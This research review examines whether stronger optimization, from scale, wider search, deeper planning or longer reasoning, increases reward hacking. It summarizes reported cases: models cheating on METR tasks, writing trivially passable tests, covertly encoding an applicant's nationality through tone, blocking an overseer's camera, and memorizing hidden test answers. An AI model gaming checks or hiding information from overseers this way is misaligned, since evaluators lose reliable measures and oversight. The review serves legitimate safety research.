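Any claim that stronger models game more, or less, needs a measure of strength that gaming doesn't affect. METR (2026) ran into this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR gives models software tasks and estimates their 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software.

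R&D World reports the three estimates that METR obtained, depending on how it scored the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

Leaving out the attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks, so the confidence interval for the middle estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement. It usually counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that this would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

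The rule for scoring cheating can make gaming appear related to capability when it isn't. Suppose two models can each solve half of a set of tasks honestly, but one of them also cheats on 20% of the set. If it cheats on tasks it can't solve honestly and cheating counts as success, it scores 70% and looks more capable than the other model. If it cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly and cheating counts as failure, it scores 30% and looks less capable.

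Whether a graph of gaming against capability slopes upwards or downwards may depend partly on how the capability test was scored. Parameter counts don't depend on scoring, but developers rarely publish them for their leading models, and models of the same size can behave very differently, as the two Qwen3 models do.

### An experiment that would separate the readings

Answering this question requires an experiment that varies model size and the amount of training against the proxy independently. The experimenters would take models of different sizes from one family, pretrained on the same data and with no earlier reinforcement learning, and train each against the same proxy. They would test each model before this training and after, say, 10, 50, 500 and 5,000 updates. The table gives invented exploit rates to illustrate what each reading might predict.

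| What pretraining mainly supplies | Model | Before training | 50 updates | 5,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits | Small | 0% | 1% | 60% |
| Exploits | Large | 1% | 40% | 90% |
| Understanding of intent | Small | 1% | 15% | 60% |
| Understanding of intent | Large | 0% | 1% | 40% |

The results after 50 updates would be the most useful, because the two readings' predictions differ most there. Studies that report only the end of training leave these results out. Both readings could also be partly right, in which case a large model might game less than a small one at first and more later.

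The experimenters should first ask each model outright to use the exploit and confirm that it can, because a low exploit rate would mean little if the model couldn't. They should also include tasks of varying difficulty, so that they can compare a large and a small model with the same rate of honest success. Otherwise the large model might game less because the task was easy for it, and the result wouldn't show whether it understood what the designers wanted.

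"The same amount of training" can mean the same number of updates or the same distance from the starting model. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the larger policy moved less far in KL divergence over the same number of updates. The experimenters would therefore need to compare models both ways, because the two comparisons might give different answers. They should also record shortfalls and declines along with exploit rates, since size could affect each differently.

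*SimHack* (2026) seems to be the closest existing work. It predicts when detectable reward hacking will begin in a training run, and its predictions tracked how the onset shifted with changes to model size, learning rate, the number of attempts sampled and the order of the questions. Comparing the onset across model sizes is part of answering the question. But the tests changed one thing at a time, so they can't separate the effect of the exploits available to a larger model from the effect of the honest task being easier for it.

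## Whether more search or longer planning at run time increases gaming

Developers can also make a system a stronger optimizer without further training, by having it compare more candidates before it answers, look more steps ahead, or work for longer. The network stays the same, so a change in its size or training can't explain any difference in how much it games the proxy. These three methods don't all have the same effect, though.

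### Comparing more candidates

The longest record comes from machine translation. A neural translation model gives every possible next word a probability based on the source sentence and the words so far. A translation's score is the sum of the logarithms of its words' probabilities, and the software searches for a translation with a high score. That score is the proxy, and the true objective is a good translation. Researchers often measure quality with BLEU, which rates how closely the wording matches human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

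There are too many possible translations to score them all, so most systems use beam search. It builds translations one word at a time and keeps only the k most probable partial translations at each step, where k is the beam width. A wider beam tends to find translations with higher scores. In older statistical systems, these translations were usually better too.

*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), by Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles, reports tests of neural systems on eight language pairs. In almost all of them, quality fell once the beam was wider than some optimum, which ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian. Quality fell mainly because wider beams produced shorter translations.

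In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) searched until they had found the highest-scoring German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. This was possible because adding a word can only lower a translation's score, so the search could safely abandon a partial translation once it scored below the best complete one found so far.

| Search | BLEU | Missed the highest-scoring translation | Empty translations |
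|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (beam width 1) | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the highest-scoring translation contained no words. Each extra word multiplies a translation's probability by a number below 1, which penalizes length. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives each word of a good translation a probability of 70%, and gives the empty translation a probability of 1 in 10,000. A good 10-word translation has a probability of about 1 in 35, so it scores higher than the empty one. A good 30-word translation has a probability of about 1 in 44,000, so it scores lower. In the experiment, the empty translation scored highest for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens.

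A narrow beam avoids this failure by accident. Many opening words are more probable than ending the sentence immediately, so beam search discards the empty translation at the first step. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that such a system needs just the right amount of search error, and they call this dependence highly unsatisfactory.

The obvious fixes helped only partly. When translations had to be at least a quarter as long as the source, exact search still produced many that were much too short. Dividing each score by the translation's length corrected the lengths, but exact search still scored slightly below an ordinary beam of 10 on the sentences it could process (36.4 against 37.0). With a larger, highly optimized model, the share of empty translations fell to 25.8%.

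Stahlberg and Byrne blame the model, but Yoshida and Goyal (2023) argue in *MAP's not dead yet* that even a perfect model of its training data could have this problem. If one training translation in 1,000 is blank by mistake, the most probable single output for a long sentence may be a blank, because the blanks are all identical while the good translations are spread over a huge number of wordings. Training translations that merely copy the source sentence cause similar trouble. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reports that when copies made up 10% of the training data, accuracy fell by more than half at every beam width above 1.

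Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, instead blame the decision to search for the single most probable translation. That translation has so little of the total probability that they consider it essentially arbitrary, even though the model's probabilities as a whole reproduce many features of real translations. If they are right, the proxy describes typical translations reasonably well but should not be maximized.

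Large language models have made the problem less visible. *Salute the Classic* (2024) tested one on German–English translation and found that wider beams brought the wording closer to the human reference, with little effect on the meaning. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) found that a beam of 5 consistently gave better translations than random sampling. But tests like these don't use very strong search. *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* (2025) left out beams as wide as 200 because they needed too much computation, and exact search because it was intractable. Yoshida and Goyal did run exact search on several versions of LLaMA-7B, and still found that some of the most probable outputs were degenerate.

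Even a modest beam width can worsen results on some tasks. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) tested Command R on requests written in one language for an answer in another. For languages outside the Indo-European family, the score for answering in the right language fell from 73.9 to 65.6 as the beam width rose from 1 to 10.

A popular alternative, minimum Bayes risk decoding, picks the candidate that agrees best with a pool of other translations according to a chosen metric, which becomes the proxy. In one test in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026), choosing by BLEURT, a learned metric, raised the BLEURT score by 6.9 points and lowered BLEU by 1.4. But enlarging the pool improved every metric. A larger pool probably gives a more accurate estimate of each candidate's quality, whereas a wider beam only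 searches more widely for a high score.

### Looking further ahead

A chess program that looks more moves ahead usually plays better, and deeper search was an important reason Deep Blue succeeded. Such a program evaluates the positions its tree search reaches, then works backwards, assuming each side will choose its best move. The evaluation is a proxy for the result of the game.

In the 1980s, Beal, Nau and Pearl studied artificial games in which searching deeper made play worse, an effect called game-tree pathology. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) summarizes this work.

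For example, suppose a program has to choose between a winning move and a losing one. Its evaluation labels each position either won or lost, and gets one position in ten wrong, at random. The program can evaluate the positions right after the two moves, or look one step deeper and evaluate the positions after each of the opponent's replies. If the two moves look equally good, it tosses a coin.

| Replies to each move | Replies that defeat the losing move | Correct choice, without looking deeper | Correct choice, one step deeper |
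|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 1 | 90% | 86% |
| 30 | 1 | 90% | 52% |

In the last row, the winning move looks good only if the evaluation is right about all 30 replies, which happens 4% of the time. Both moves therefore nearly always look lost, and when they do, the program chooses between them by coin flip.

The example fits the conditions under which Nau and others (2010) found pathology to be most pronounced: many moves per position, large differences in value between neighbouring positions, and an evaluation with few distinct levels. A finer evaluation would break many of the ties in the example. Nau and others also found that pathology was not widespread in real games, though it could occur in parts of chess and some variants of the board game Kalah.

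Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, ran one game-playing program with two evaluations. Deeper search led to worse decisions when the evaluation recognized wins only at the end of the game, but not when it recognized wins at various earlier points. So deeper search is safer when it reaches positions where the proxy is more reliable.

Planning can also fail because the system has learned an inaccurate model of what its actions do. Jiang and others proved a limit on the resulting loss in 2015, which *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) restates. Planners usually discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ for each step of delay, which gives an effective planning horizon of H = 1/(1 − γ) steps. The limit can then take the form

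loss ≤ R × [(H* − H) + 2H²ε], with ε = √(ln(2SAP/δ) / 2n)

where H* is the horizon that the designers care about, R is the largest possible reward for one step, and n is the number of observations of each action in each situation. S and A are the numbers of situations and actions, P is the number of policies that could turn out to be optimal at horizon H, and δ is the chance that the limit fails to hold.

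As the horizon lengthens, the first term falls because the planner ignores less of the future, and the second rises because errors in the model accumulate over more steps. If ε stays fixed, the limit is lowest at H = 1/(4ε). With ε = 0.025 that is 10 steps, and with a hundred times as much data it is 100 steps. (P also grows with the horizon, though apparently only gradually.) In the experiments, intermediate horizons also worked best, and the best horizon lengthened as the model became more accurate.

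P is close to what Pan and colleagues call optimization power. A longer horizon gives the planner more policies to choose from, and so more chances to choose one that looks good only because the model is wrong.

The trade-off persists in recent systems. *HaM-World* (2026) kept a trained model's parameters fixed and varied only how far ahead it planned. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, three of the four scores were between 8.8% and 85.8% lower than at the usual horizon of 6, although planning took three to five times as much computation. This is evidence that planning further ahead can lower the true score, but the cause was errors in the model's predictions rather than a badly chosen objective.

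### Planning towards a flawed reward

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested what a longer horizon does when the reward itself is flawed. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours an action partly for the rewards that come later, so it can reinforce an early step whose only use is to make a later exploit possible. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes those later rewards from the calculation:

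ordinary training: reward now + discounted later rewards

MONA: reward now + an overseer's approval

The overseer bases approval on how useful they expect the action to be later, and the approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. An agent can still learn to carry out a long plan, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer.

They compared the two methods in three environments:

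- **Writing tests and code.** A language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then a program that had to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered.
- **Reviewing loans.** A language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time.
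- **Pushing boxes.** An agent in a grid earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step. A camera ended the task after the first box, unless the agent had blocked its view with the other box.

With ordinary training, the first model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. It earned a higher visible reward than the MONA model but did much worse on hidden, high-quality tests. The second model learned to signal the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary without mentioning it, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its decisions got much worse when the researchers changed only the nationality, while the MONA model's did not.

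These two tasks had only two steps each, and the researchers varied the horizon during training, not at run time. The trained models did the same kind of computation when they answered, so the planning was amortized in the sense used earlier.

The box-pushing task bears more directly on planning depth. The researchers calculated the agent's best actions with a method that chooses much like a planner looking a fixed number of steps ahead. Suppose the honest route takes 10 steps and blocking the camera to score twice takes 25. The honest route then earns 0.90 points and the exploit earns 1.75, but most of the exploit's advantage comes at the end. With accurate approval, agents with a short horizon did the task as intended, and those with a longer horizon blocked the camera. With less accurate approval, an agent with too short a horizon failed at the task altogether, so some planning helped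 before more of it became harmful.

MONA doesn't prevent single-step exploits, such as a program that stores the expected test answers. It also doesn't prevent multi-step exploits if the approval depends on real outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on decisions by a frozen copy of the loan model, the agent again learned to signal nationality through its tone. The method can also rule out good plans that an overseer doesn't understand, and they don't recommend it for current systems.

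### Reasoning or working for longer

A model that reasons for longer may not be searching more broadly or deeply. It can use the extra reasoning to look for exploits, to work through the task honestly, or to reconsider an exploit that came to mind first. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest that more reasoning should reduce exploits if they are mostly instinctive and the model's reasoning is mostly well-intentioned, but should increase them if they come from deliberate reasoning.

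The study tested six models at low and high reasoning effort. For the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, low effort meant 2,480 tokens of reasoning and high effort meant 16,000. All six models gamed their tasks more often at high effort, with the largest differences among OpenAI's models. The error bars overlapped for three of the six. If effort made no difference and the models' results were independent, the chance of all six rising would be 1 in 64. But the models faced the same eight settings, so their results aren't fully independent, and the evidence for an average increase is moderate at best.

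The average also combines increases and decreases in gaming. More effort reduced gaming in at least one setting for every model. In the sales task, the Claude models recorded invalid sales less often at high effort, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so more often. The two Claude models' exploit rates were also highest, or tied for highest, with no reasoning. For these models, a little reasoning seems to have reduced gaming before more reasoning raised it again, which doesn't fit a steady increase with optimization power.

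In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues tested longer work by placing each coding agent inside a search loop that repeatedly asked it to improve a program. They ran the loop in three ways. AIDE branches out from the version with the best score on the visible tests. Linear keeps revising the latest version and submits the last one. Autoresearch also follows a single chain but keeps the version with the best visible score. Zhao and colleagues work at Weco AI, which develops AIDE, but their results don't consistently favour it.

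With Claude Code, the gap between the visible and hidden pass rates was 43 to 48 points under all three methods. With Codex, AIDE produced the highest hidden scores and Autoresearch had the largest gap. With OpenCode, AIDE had the largest gap. The typical gap never closed as the search continued, and it grew in the later steps under AIDE and Linear. The gaps in the worst runs often grew too.

A growing gap is a larger shortfall, in the terms used earlier, but not necessarily a decline, because the programs may still have been improving. If a program's visible pass rate rises from 60% to 98% while its hidden pass rate rises from 50% to 70%, the program has improved even though the gap has grown from 10 points to 28.

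An earlier study by the same group, included as an appendix, measured something closer to exploitation. Agents tried to speed up 43 small programs for graphics chips. The proxy was the speed of each program on its own, and the true objective was the speed of training a full model that used it. The gap between the share of tasks with a proxy gain and the share with a real gain grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. The abstract calls these figures rates of reward hacking, but some of the cases may not be hacking. If a program takes up 1% of training time, doubling its speed shortens training by only 0.5%, which is easy to miss in a noisy measurement.

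The researchers also used some of the run-time computation to have the agent review its own work for signs of reward hacking, but this didn't reliably reduce gaming. When the agent did the review after each significant improvement in the proxy, the hacking rate on the graphics tasks fell from 78.5% to 59.1%. On a second set of tasks, which involved scheduling and packing, the rate rose from 44.1% to 64.8% with the same review.

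### When search finds honest solutions

Longer search gives a system more chances to find an honest solution as well as an exploit. The outcome should depend heavily on which of the two scores higher on the proxy. Suppose each candidate has a 10% chance of being an honest solution and a 1% chance of being an exploit, and otherwise fails. The search keeps the candidate with the highest proxy score and breaks ties at random. The table shows how often it ends with an exploit.

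| Candidates | Honest solution scores higher | Equal scores | Exploit scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 4% | 6% | 10% |
| 100 | Almost never | 9% | 63% |
| 1,000 | Almost never | 9% | Almost always |

If the honest solution scores higher, the exploit rate rises at first, while honest solutions are still hard to find, and then falls to zero. With equal scores, the exploit rate rises ninefold before leveling off at 9%, and honest success rises from 10% to 91%. Someone who tracked only the exploit rate might miss that the extra search mostly produced honest solutions. If the exploit scores higher, honest success rises from 10% to 59% with ten candidates, then falls to 37% with a hundred and to almost zero with a thousand.

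The SpecBench compiler that memorized its tests is an example of an exploit that scores higher than an honest solution. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE compared only the visible scores, so it discarded this compiler in favor of the memorized answers, which scored 97%.

A search that gave the agent more time to improve the first compiler might have found an honest solution that passed every visible test. So extra search is more likely to help when an honest solution can get the top proxy score and the agent is capable of producing it. It is more likely to do harm when an exploit can score higher than any honest solution, as with a long translation that can never be as probable as an empty one.

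Rarer exploits are harder to detect in advance. If an exploit scores higher than any honest solution but makes up only one candidate in 10,000, a developer who tests searches of ten candidates will see it about once in 1,000 searches. Someone who later runs the same model with 100,000 candidates per search will get the exploit almost every time.
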